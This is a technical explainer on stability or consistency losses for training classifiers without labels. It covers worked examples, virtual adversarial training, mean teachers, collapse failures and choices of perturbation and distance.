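# Stability-based unsupervised losses: using consistency under perturbation in place of labels

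## What a stability loss measures

A stability loss, also called a consistency loss, measures how much a model's outputs differ across slightly altered copies of the same input. Computing it requires the model and the inputs but no record of the correct answers, so it is useful when data is easy to collect but slow to label, as with photographs that a person must look at one by one. Researchers use such losses to train image classifiers from few labels, to adjust models after deployment and to estimate accuracy, and they have also applied the idea to language models. All of these uses depend on the assumption that consistent answers are also correct, which is often true, although a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

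### From a labelled loss to an unlabelled one

A classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox computes one raw score per class, called a logit, for each photograph. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives class probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. For example, logits of 1.95, 0.70 and 0 become probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat. The model's confidence is that probability, 0.70, and the logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, 1.25. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out the probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it is 0.80 in this example, compared with 0 when one class has all the probability and 1.10 when three classes have a third each.

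Ordinary training compares these probabilities with a label, usually by cross-entropy. For one photograph, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. The loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the photograph shows a cat, and −log 0.20, or 1.61, if it shows a dog. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the loss. Without a label, the loss can't be computed, because there is no way to tell which of the three probabilities to use.

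A stability loss compares a model's output with another output of the same model instead of with a label. The researcher perturbs the input in a way meant to leave the right answer unchanged, such as by rotating an image slightly or rewording a question. The model processes both versions, and the loss measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, using a measure such as squared difference or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The latter, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero only when the distributions p and q are identical, and its value generally changes when p and q are swapped.

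Suppose the researcher makes three copies of the photograph, and the model's outputs are these:

| Copy | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly brighter | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rotated by two degrees | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Heavily compressed | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Write f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the three rows. One natural stability loss adds up the squared differences over every pair:

‖f₁ − f₂‖² + ‖f₁ − f₃‖² + ‖f₂ − f₃‖² = 0.02 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.28

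Most of the total comes from the compressed copy, where the predicted class changes from cat to dog. (The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the brighter and the compressed copy is 0.21 in one direction and 0.23 in the other.) Training on this loss makes the three predictions more similar, but the loss doesn't determine whether they should converge on cat or dog.

A cruder measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation changes the predicted class. This photograph would count towards it. The rate is easy to interpret but awkward to train on. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every predicted class the same, so training has no direction in which to improve the rate. The squared differences avoid this problem because they change smoothly with the weights.

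### Two starting points in 2016

Two papers from 2016 gave the method its present form, though neither was quite the first. *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (Bachman, Alsharif and Precup, 2014) had perturbed the network instead of the input. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random units, in effect turns one network into many slightly different ones. The paper added a penalty that made these networks behave similarly, and it also worked on unlabelled data.

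Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, combined both kinds of perturbation. When training involves random crops, rotations or dropout, the same image gives different outputs on different passes through the network, yet it belongs to only one class. Their "transformation/stability" loss passes each image through the network four or five times and sums the squared differences between the outputs over all pairs of passes, as in the worked example. They added this loss to an ordinary supervised loss on the labelled images.

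The gains were large when labels were scarce. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a network trained on only 100 labelled images had a test error of 5.44%. Adding the stability loss on all the training images reduced the error to 0.76%. This experiment did not alter the images, so all the variation came from randomness inside the network. When Sajjadi and colleagues gave the network every label, the stability loss reduced the error only slightly, from 0.32% to 0.29%.

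Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, had plenty of labels and a different complaint. Their example is a pair of neighbouring video frames that look the same to a person. A strong image classifier of the time gave "fox" a score of 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. Their remedy adds a stability term to the labelled loss:

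L = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

Here x is the clean image, x′ is a copy with random noise added to every pixel, L₀ is the ordinary labelled loss, D is a distance between the outputs for x and x′, and α is the weight on the stability term. For classification, the paper names the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, but its printed formula is a cross-entropy between the two outputs.

On clean images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the stabilised network was right 77.9% of the time and the original 77.8%, a difference well within statistical error. On severely compressed JPEG versions, the stabilised network reached 67.9% and the original 61.1%. The copies used in training had contained only pixel noise, so the benefit carried over to a kind of damage absent from training.

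### The contrast with data augmentation

Data augmentation, already a standard practice in 2016, also rotates, crops and distorts training images, but it gives every copy the label of the original and applies the labelled loss to each one. In the worked example, its total loss is about 1.8 if the label is cat and about 3.5 if it is dog, while the stability loss is 0.28 in both cases. A stability loss can therefore be computed on unlabelled images, whereas augmentation needs a label for every image it copies.

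The two methods also differ when labels are available. Zheng and colleagues never apply the labelled loss to the noisy copies, because training the network to solve the original task on badly degraded images made it worse on good ones. When they trained an image-ranking network with that loss on noisy copies, its score on their benchmark dropped from 7,312 to 6,300 with moderate noise and to 5,065 with stronger noise.

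*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) repeated the comparison on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with many noise strengths and settings. Augmentation with noise beat stability training only near the noise level used to select the best model, and only when every training image was noisy. At other levels it did worse, and with some settings it badly damaged the network. Stability training's results varied much less across settings. The comparison is not perfectly even, because stability training processes both a clean and a noisy version of each image at every step, which doubles the raw data. But doubling the training time for augmentation improved its best result only marginally.

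*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) compares consistency with augmentation in linear regression with N labelled examples, d input features and label noise of variance σ². If the perturbations change d_aug independent directions in the input but not the right answer, a model that must give identical outputs on all copies of an input can place no weight on those directions. It has only d − d_aug quantities left to estimate, and its expected excess error is (d − d_aug)σ²/N. Augmentation only encourages the model to ignore those directions, so its error is (d − d_aug + d′)σ²/N, where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug and depends on the perturbations. With 30 features, 50 examples, unit noise and 25 disturbed directions, the consistent model's error is 0.1, and augmentation adds d′/50 to that. The proof requires perturbations that leave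 the right answer unchanged. When they change it slightly, Yang and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty of limited weight.

### Perfect scores for wrong answers

Every experiment so far has used some labels. Without any, the stability loss has useless solutions. The simplest is a network that outputs (1, 0, 0), meaning "cat", for every input. All copies of an image then receive the same output, so every difference is zero and the loss is at its minimum. *MUSCLE* (2020), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, uses this case to explain why a consistency loss cannot teach a network anything meaningful by itself.

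Sajjadi and colleagues also warned of trivial solutions, and added a second term that pushes each output towards a single class. This term rules out vague outputs, such as a probability of one third for each of three classes, but a model that always answers "cat" with full confidence still minimises both terms. In their experiments, the labelled images had to prevent this.

Collapse of this kind also happens in practice. *SemiCurv* (2022) deals with finding thin, line-like structures in images, where background pixels far outnumber the rest, and points out that a network can reach zero squared-error loss by marking every pixel as background. *An Empirical Study of the Collapsing Problem* (2020) recorded collapse during the training of a network to locate human joints, using heatmaps that should light up at each joint. Training on labelled images as well did not prevent it. The heatmaps for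 those images grew stronger, but the heatmaps for unlabelled images, where only the consistency loss applied, faded to zero, and accuracy on held-out images fell to 0.9%.

A less obvious failure, which involves no collapse, is a model that separates cats from dogs perfectly but swaps their names. In the table above, this amounts to exchanging the first two columns. Every pairwise difference stays the same, so the loss is still 0.28. If the original model has a loss of zero, so does the swapped one, even though it mislabels every cat and dog. For ten digits, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names to the groups, all with the same stability loss, and only one is correct. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, therefore claim only that a stable classifier can, under suitable conditions, recover the true classes "up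 to a permutation of the labels". No method can do better without outside information about which group is which.

That outside information, the anchor, ties stable predictions to the right classes. It can be a few labels, an already trained model, or a constraint on how often each class should appear. These anchors don't all rule out the same errors. Requiring that a third of the photographs be cats, a third dogs and a third foxes excludes "always cat" but still allows the swap. A trained model can settle the names through pseudo-labels, which are its predictions used as if they were true labels, but these also pass on any names it has confused.

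### Agreement is not accuracy

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) distinguish accuracy, which measures a model's agreement with the true label, from consistency, which measures its agreement with itself. Researchers use a few standard tools to test empirically whether consistency is a useful guide to accuracy.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from stability, because a model can be 99% confident on every perturbed copy of an input and wrong on all of them. Poorly calibrated models can be overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models were underconfident on familiar data, while earlier generations had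 tended to be overconfident.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as blurred or noisy photographs after training on sharp ones. Hekler and colleagues tested 95 artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. Stability losses are of interest under shift because the new data usually has no labels.

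Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to show how well a score such as instability separates wrong predictions from right ones. For instability, AUROC is the probability that a random wrong prediction is less stable than a random right one. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong prediction was less stable than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

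### The assumption about harmless changes

Stability losses rely on the assumption that inputs joined by harmless changes share a label. Yang and colleagues write this as P(y | x) = P(y | A(x)), so the probability of each label y is the same for an input x and its altered version A(x). If an altered copy of one photograph coincides with an altered copy of another, the two photographs should also share a label, and a chain of such overlaps can spread one label far through unlabelled data. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) derives a bound on the error of this kind of learning. One term in the bound grows as more perturbations link inputs with different labels, and is zero when none do.

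Whether a change is harmless depends on the task. A cat rotated by 180 degrees is still a cat, but a 6 becomes a 9, and a loss that penalizes different answers for the two digits would train the network to confuse them. Sajjadi and colleagues rotated photographs of house numbers by at most 20 degrees in either direction. Text has no such simple limit, and it is easy to change the meaning by accident. Removing "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" barely changes the sentence but changes the right answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), which trains language models to give the same answer under different wordings of a prompt, assumes that its prompt templates preserve the meaning.

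## How the loss is computed from perturbed copies

To compute a stability loss on an input x, a researcher has to choose the perturbed copies x₁, …, xₙ, a target t to compare their predictions with, a distance D between two predictions, and a rule for combining the n distances. If the rule is a plain average, the loss is

L(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ D(t, f(xᵢ))

Methods with different names often differ in only one of these four choices. The perturbation probably matters most, since it determines which changes the model learns to ignore. In *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ghosh and Thiery (2021) argue that the quality of the perturbation is the dominant factor in these methods' performance.

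### Random noise

The simplest perturbation adds independent Gaussian noise to every input value. When the noise is small, a short calculation gives the expected loss. Write the copy as x + σz, where σ is the scale of the noise and the entries of z are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. To first order,

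f(x + σz) ≈ f(x) + σJz

so the squared difference between the two predictions is about σ²‖Jz‖², or σ²zᵀJᵀJz. On averaging over the noise, the products of different entries of z vanish and each squared entry contributes one. What remains is the trace of JᵀJ, the sum of its diagonal entries:

E‖f(x + σz) − f(x)‖² ≈ σ² tr(JᵀJ) = σ²‖J‖²_F

The last term is the squared Frobenius norm, which adds up the squares of all the entries of J. The loss therefore penalises local sensitivity equally in every direction. If both copies carry independent noise, their difference has twice the variance and the result doubles.

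*There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) proves this result and extends it to small random changes in the network's weights, where derivatives with respect to the weights replace J. For a linear model, J is the weight matrix, so the stability loss reduces to weight decay, a long-established penalty on large weights.

A classifier's sensitivity depends heavily on where the input lies. For example, a two-class model with a single input value x, whose probability for the first class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a squared Jacobian norm of 2p²(1 − p)². This is 0.125 at the decision boundary, where p is 0.5, and about 0.0002 where p is 0.99. Training can reduce the loss by moving the boundary away from the inputs, but also by flattening the whole function until its output barely changes with the input.

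### Image augmentations

With pixel noise, the loss penalises sensitivity equally in all directions in the space of images, but few of these directions lead from one natural photograph to another. Rotations, shifts, flips and colour changes keep the perturbed copies closer to real images. Ghosh and Thiery extend the calculation to such augmentations. If a small augmentation moves the input by εv, where v is random, the expected squared difference is about ε²E‖Jv‖². The loss then penalises sensitivity only in the directions in which the augmentations move the input.

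Ghosh and Thiery tested how much it matters to cover these directions, using artificial data with two classes. Each example had 100 input values but lay on a curved surface with only 10 dimensions, and the model received 10 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. When the augmentations explored fewer of the 10 dimensions, the model did worse on new data. Likewise, shifts and rotations cover only a few of the ways photographs of one object vary, which is a reason to add elastic distortions and changes in pixel intensity.

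The Jacobian formula is inaccurate for larger augmentations. Shifting a photograph by several pixels, for example, changes the pixel values in a way that no linear approximation captures. Computing the loss from actual copies therefore has an advantage over penalising derivatives, because it uses the shifted images themselves.

Small details of the augmentation can affect the error. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) compare two random copies of each image, a method they call the Π-model. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they found that giving both copies the same random left-right flip reduced the error by about half a percentage point compared with flipping each copy independently.

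### The worst case within a small radius

A random perturbation may miss the direction in which the model's prediction is most sensitive. Virtual adversarial training instead approximates the perturbation r, of length at most ε, that changes the prediction most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and examined it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). It needs no label because it measures the change from the model's current prediction, whereas ordinary adversarial training looks for the perturbation that takes the prediction furthest from the true label.

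For each input x, one training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the prediction p on the clean input and hold it fixed.
2. Draw a random direction d of length one, and move the input a tiny distance ξ along it. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 0.000001.
3. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the prediction at x + ξd, and take its gradient g with respect to the displacement.
4. Rescale this gradient to length ε, which gives the perturbation r = εg/‖g‖.
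5. Hold r fixed, compute the divergence between p and the prediction at x + r, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The small random displacement in step 2 is necessary because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed input, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. Near that minimum, the divergence is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the gradient at ξd is approximately ξHd. Multiplying d by H stretches it most along the direction of greatest curvature, which is the direction needed for the perturbation. For example, if two directions have curvatures 100 and 1 and the random draw is (0.6, 0.8), multiplication gives (60, 0.8). Rescaled to length one, this is about (0.9999, 0.013), which is almost exactly the sensitive direction after a single step.

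Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the new direction, which is called power iteration, would improve the approximation. On CIFAR-10, however, extra repetitions did not lower the test error, which was 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four repetitions. Miyato and colleagues infer that one direction dominated the others by a wide margin in their experiments, and warn that this may not hold for other data or models. With one repetition, each training step requires three backward passes through the network, including the one for the labelled loss.

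The worst-case search also did better than random noise of the same kind. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a smaller network, the test error was 14.87% for virtual adversarial training and 18.56% for random perturbations.

### What to compare the copies with

The target that takes the least computation is the model's own prediction on the clean input. Ghosh and Thiery's version of the loss, like virtual adversarial training, blocks the gradient through this target, so the training step treats it as a constant and adjusts the weights only to change the prediction on the perturbed copy.

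Suppose the clean photograph from the earlier example gets (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and fox, and its compressed copy gets (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). With squared error and the gradient blocked through the clean prediction, training pulls the compressed copy's prediction towards cat. Without blocking, it pulls both predictions towards their midpoint, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10), although they can't move independently because they share all their weights. Blocking therefore favours the clean prediction, which helps if the model is more accurate on clean images but hurts if that prediction is wrong.

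A second possibility is to compare each copy with the average prediction over all of them. For squared error, this is the same thing as comparing every pair. The three predictions in the earlier table have the average (0.567, 0.333, 0.100), and their squared distances from it add up to 0.0933. Multiplying by the number of copies gives 0.28, exactly the pairwise total. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance, comparison with the average gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

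JS = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), where p̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ

*How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) uses this loss to train image classifiers, with one clean image and two augmented copies. It takes the formula from AugMix, which mixes several augmentations of one image. The gradient normally passes through the average as well as through the individual predictions, as it does in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021), which trains with the same kind of loss.

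Both kinds of target come from the model in its current state, so they fluctuate with every training step and every random copy. Laine and Aila's temporal ensembling reduces this fluctuation by keeping a running average of the predictions for each training input. After each pass through the data, the stored value Z becomes αZ + (1 − α)z, where z is the newest prediction and α is a number between zero and one. The target is Z divided by a factor that corrects for Z starting at zero. This method needs only one perturbed copy per input in each pass, so it trains about twice as fast as the Π-model. However, each target changes only once per pass, which is slow when the dataset is large.

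Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, average the weights of the network instead. They keep two versions of it, a student that learns in the usual way and a teacher whose weights θ′ slowly follow the student's weights θ:

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ

The teacher's prediction on one perturbed copy is the target for the student's prediction on another. The teacher's weights are an exponential moving average of the student's, with decay rate α. Tarvainen and Valpola set α to 0.99 early in training, when the student improves quickly and its old weights are soon out of date, and to 0.999 later. At 0.999, the contribution of a given set of weights falls to about 37% of its initial size after 1,000 steps. The method still needs perturbations, and it performed badly with neither image augmentation nor dropout.

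Researchers disagree about whether the teacher improves the final model. Tarvainen and Valpola reported large gains when labels were scarce. With 250 labels, their error on house numbers was 4.35%, compared with 9.69% for the Π-model. Ghosh and Thiery proved that training with the teacher reaches the same solution as the Π-model when the training steps are very small. Once the student's weights stop changing, the average of its past weights catches up with its current weights, and teacher and student become identical. In their experiments on artificial data, four averaging rates all gave the same final result as the Π-model. They suggest that the reported gains may be due to chance, poor comparisons or some effect of larger steps.

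Results from Athiwaratkun and colleagues favour the last explanation. They found that a network trained with a stability loss keeps changing its predictions. Between the 170th and 180th pass through the data, the predicted class changed on 7.1% of test images for the Π-model and 6.1% with a teacher, compared with 3.9% for training on labels alone. They also averaged the weights of a Π-model without using the average as a teacher. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, this reduced the error only from 21.85% to 21.70%, while a network trained with a teacher reached 18.78%. So the teacher's benefit came mostly from better targets during training, and it seems to depend on steps too large for Ghosh and Thiery's limit to apply.

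Many targets that come from the model are wrong early in training. If the stability loss has too much weight at that stage, agreement with the wrong targets outweighs the labels, and the model stops learning. Tarvainen and Valpola call this confirmation bias. Laine and Aila raised the weight gradually from zero over the first 80 passes through the data, and found that the network easily got stuck in a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully if the weight increased faster.

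### Squared error, divergence or a change of label

The distance determines which disagreements count. For a small change δ in the probabilities p, the squared error is Σδᵢ², while the Kullback–Leibler divergence is about ½Σδᵢ²/pᵢ. Dividing by pᵢ gives changes in improbable classes much more weight. Two pairs of predictions show the effect:

| First prediction | Second prediction | Squared error | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Does the predicted class change? |
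|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.9999, 0.0001) | 0.0002 | 0.036 | No |
| (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.0200 | 0.020 | Yes |

The squared error is a hundred times larger for the second pair than for the first. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, however, is larger for the first pair, even though both of its predictions strongly favour the same class.

This may be one reason why squared error has often worked better in training. Laine and Aila found it slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy. Tarvainen and Valpola compared it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence using a family of losses that runs from one to the other. Each loss mixes both predictions with a uniform distribution before computing the divergence, and as the uniform share approaches 100%, the suitably rescaled divergence becomes squared error. Squared error gave the best results in the family. This could be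 because it in effect discounts the confidence of both predictions, and neural networks are often overconfident, but Tarvainen and Valpola did not test this explanation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in their ImageNet experiment.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence also requires a choice of direction. When the target t is fixed, KL(t ‖ q) differs from the cross-entropy between t and q only by a constant, so training on it is equivalent to supervised training with the model's own probabilities as the label. This suits a clean image and its noisy copy, because the prediction for the clean image is the natural reference. Two rotated or cropped versions of a photograph have no such reference, so Laermann and colleagues average the divergences in both directions.

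The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to a class to which p gives nonzero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this because it never exceeds the logarithm of the number of classes (*Fed-AugMix*, 2024).

Label disagreement measures only whether the predicted class changes, not how much the probabilities change. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* uses the complementary measure, the share of training images whose predicted class is the same on the original and on an augmented copy. This is useful for monitoring a model because its value doesn't depend on the loss used in training. Like the inconsistency rate, it is awkward to train on. It is also a much weaker requirement than matching the probabilities, since predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 for cat count as agreement.

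### Marginal entropy

All the distances so far are zero when the copies agree, however unsure the model is. *Self-paced and self-consistent co-training for semi-supervised image segmentation* (2020) describes this as an important drawback of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and adds a term that rewards confidence. At that term's strongest setting, the combined loss is the entropy of the average prediction. When the average is taken over perturbed copies, this is called the marginal entropy. MEMO, a method for adapting a model to a single test input, minimises it.

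Marginal entropy has no explicit term for disagreement, but one appears when it is written out. Let H stand for entropy and c for a class. Since the average p̄ is (1/n)Σᵢpᵢ,

H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log p̄_c = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c pᵢ_c log p̄_c

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between copy i's prediction and the average. Cross-entropy always equals the entropy of the first distribution plus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the second, so

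H(p̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first term on the right is the mean entropy of the predictions for the copies, and the second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those predictions. Neither can be negative, so the marginal entropy is zero only if the model predicts the same class with full confidence for every copy.

Suppose two copies get the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Their average is (0.75, 0.25), which has an entropy of 0.562 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The separate entropies are 0.325 and 0.673, with a mean of 0.499. The divergences from the average are 0.072 and 0.054, with a mean of 0.063. The two parts add up as they should:

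0.562 = 0.499 + 0.063

Most of the marginal entropy comes from uncertainty in the individual predictions, and only about a ninth comes from disagreement between them. It falls only when the average prediction becomes more confident, so making the copies agree is not enough to reduce it. If both predictions moved to (0.75, 0.25), the divergence would fall to zero, but the mean entropy would rise to 0.562 and the marginal entropy would stay the same. Confident individual predictions are not enough either if they disagree. Predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) each have an entropy of only 0.056, but their average is an even split, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes, 0.693.

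The same identity also works when a label is available. *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) includes the label as one more distribution in a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. The loss then splits into two terms, one that pulls the average prediction towards the label and one that pulls the predictions for the copies towards each other.

Marginal entropy does not depend on which class is correct. If the model predicts (0.01, 0.99) for two perturbed copies, the marginal entropy is 0.056 whether the second class is right or wrong. Minimising it therefore makes the model more confident in whichever class the average prediction already favours.

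### Mean, maximum and the number of copies

Averaging over copies measures typical instability, and taking the maximum measures the worst. The two can differ greatly when the input has many values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If a model responds to change in only one direction in this space, a random perturbation produces on average 1/3,072 of the squared change produced by the worst perturbation of the same length. The worst of nine random copies would typically produce only about a thousandth of that maximum squared change. This is why virtual adversarial training uses the gradient to find its perturbation instead of sampling.

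Part of the worst-case method's advantage over random perturbations could still come from a steadier training signal, since random directions vary from step to step. Miyato and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations. This made the random method's signal about as steady as the worst-case method's at the start of training, but the random method still did worse, even with its best loss weight. They interpret this to mean that correcting the model where it is most sensitive works better than smoothing it equally in all directions.

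For losses that average over random copies, a few copies are enough. The Π-model uses two. Sajjadi and colleagues found that five worked slightly better than the other numbers they tried, but the difference between four and five was insignificant. Using more copies also reduced the number of training passes, which partly offset the extra computation. *Fed-AugMix* reports that comparing a clean image with two augmented copies works better than comparing it with one, and that a third adds computation for only a marginal gain.

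Athiwaratkun and colleagues derive a formula that helps to explain this. With m inputs and n noisy copies of each, the estimate of the average squared Jacobian norm has variance

(1/m)(V + 2T/n)

where V measures how much the squared norm differs between inputs, and T, the average of ‖JᵀJ‖²_F, reflects the randomness of the noise. More copies reduce only the second term, while more inputs reduce both. For a fixed total of perturbed copies, the estimate is therefore most precise with one copy each of many different inputs. Unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, so this is rarely hard to arrange.

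The inconsistency rate rises with the number of perturbed copies because an image counts as inconsistent if any copy changes the prediction. If each random copy independently has a 5% chance of changing the predicted class, twenty copies have a 64% chance of producing at least one change. Inconsistency rates are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same number and kind of perturbations.

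### Errors that all copies share

Averaging the predictions themselves, as temporal ensembling does and as marginal entropy requires, can also make them more accurate. Write the prediction on copy i as

f(xᵢ) = y + b + eᵢ

where y is the correct output, b is an error common to all copies of this input, and eᵢ is a random error with mean zero and variance s². If the random errors are independent, the average over n copies has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. More copies shrink the second part towards zero and leave the first unchanged.

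Suppose the probability a two-class model gives to the correct class varies from copy to copy, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A single copy gives the wrong class about 31% of the time. The average of 16 copies has a standard deviation of only 0.025 and is wrong about 2% of the time. If the mean is 0.45 instead, averaging 16 copies reduces the chance of a correct answer from about 31% to about 2%.

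The stability loss cannot detect the common error b, because the difference between two copies is eᵢ − eⱼ, in which both y and b cancel. Training on the loss reduces the random part, but the loss does not push b in either direction. A slowly updated teacher has the same limitation, because averaging over time removes fluctuations between training steps but preserves a mistake that the student makes at every step.

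### Too weak and too strong

A model learns almost nothing from very weak perturbations. By the Jacobian formula, noise a tenth as strong produces a loss a hundredth as large, so as the noise weakens, the loss soon becomes negligible next to the labelled loss. Ghosh and Thiery used a perturbation strength of 0.3 in most of their experiments on artificial data. When they reduced it to 0.03, the final performance was the same as with no stability loss. A larger weight on the loss can partly compensate. For small perturbations in virtual adversarial training, only the product of the weight and ε² matters. But the model then learns to keep its predictions stable only very close to each input, and a larger change in the image can still alter them.

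Strong perturbations can fail even when they preserve the label in principle. At a strength of 1.0, Ghosh and Thiery's model generalised poorly because the perturbed copies differed too much from the test examples, although every copy still lay on the same surface as the real data. Miyato and colleagues saw something similar on photographs. The best perturbation size ε for CIFAR-10 produced images "on the verge of total corruption" to the human eye, and larger values forced the model to give smooth predictions on images that no longer looked natural.

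Researchers have to find the useful range of perturbation strengths by experiment. They cannot choose the strength by minimizing the stability loss, because the loss is lowest when there is no perturbation. Instead, they usually measure accuracy on labelled validation images. Tarvainen and Valpola acknowledge that they kept more labels for this purpose than a real application would have.

When a perturbation changes the correct answer, more weight on the loss makes matters worse. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency*, trained a classifier on handwritten sixes and nines, with copies rotated by 180 degrees, and tested it on digits rotated by 45 degrees. They gave each rotated copy its correct new label, while a Kullback–Leibler stability term pushed the model to give both versions the same answer. The model struggled to match one trained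 without any rotated copies, and its accuracy fell as the weight on the stability term grew. Huang and colleagues got better results by comparing how well the model fits each copy's own label:

(√ℓ(x, y) − √ℓ(x′, y′))²

Here ℓ is the labelled loss, y is the label of the original image x, and y′ is the label of the rotated copy x′. This term allows the answer to change with the image, but it needs labels for both versions, so it can't be computed on unlabelled data.

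## Replacing most of the labels in training

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones. Each training step takes a batch of both kinds and reduces the sum

L = L_labelled + λ · L_stability

Here L_labelled is the cross-entropy on the labelled batch, L_stability is a stability loss on the unlabelled batch, and λ sets the balance between them. The labels name groups of inputs, and the stability loss spreads each name to unlabelled inputs.

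In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) use a graph to show how labels spread between inputs. Each point is an input, and a line joins two points if a perturbation can turn one into the other. If perturbations never change the right answer, all the points in a connected group belong to the same class, so one label is enough for the whole group. Ordinary augmentation carries a label only to the direct neighbours of a labelled point. In an illustration with 15 points, it determines the labels of 9, while the stability loss determines all 15. With simpler perturbations, which connect fewer points, the numbers are 7 and 10.

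The same picture shows how many labels are enough. If a random labelled example falls in group i with probability Pᵢ, the chance that m labels leave a new example in a group without any label is

Σᵢ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)^m

If perturbations connect the data into ten groups of equal size and 40 randomly chosen examples are labeled, the chance that a given group contains no labeled example is 1.5%. If weaker perturbations leave the same data in 100 equal groups, the chance is 67%. Better perturbations can therefore reduce the number of labels needed. This argument assumes that perturbations never change an example's class, but real ones sometimes do.

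### What rules out a constant answer

The network that always answers "cat" has a perfect stability loss, but its labelled loss is infinite as soon as one labelled photograph shows a dog. The labels are therefore the basic safeguard against this failure, but a large network can fit a handful of labelled images and still give the same answer for all other images. Something similar happened to the joint-locating network described earlier, whose heatmaps faded only on unlabelled images. Most methods add further constraints for this reason.

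The penalty that Sajjadi and colleagues use against indecisive predictions is the mutual-exclusivity loss. For class probabilities f₁, …, f_C it is

−Σₖ fₖ Πₗ≠ₖ (1 − fₗ)

A term in the sum is large only if class k has a high probability and every other class has a low one. With three classes, an even split gives −0.44, the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) gives −0.58, and (1, 0, 0) gives the minimum, −1. On MNIST with 100 labels, adding this penalty to the stability loss reduced the error from 0.76% to 0.55%. That difference is small compared with the variation between random choices of the 100 labels. On photographs of house numbers with 1% of the labels, the two losses together reduced the error from 12.25% to 6.03%.

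This penalty still allows the model to give the same answer for every input, but a constraint on class frequencies rules that out. ReMixMatch, a method from 2019, keeps a running average of the model's predictions on unlabelled images. It multiplies each new prediction by the class frequencies among the labels, divides by the running average, and rescales the result to add up to one. The more the model favours one class on average, the more this correction lowers that class's probability. Suppose the labels are split evenly between cat, dog and fox, but the model's average prediction is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). A prediction of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) then becomes (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), so the training target changes from cat to dog.

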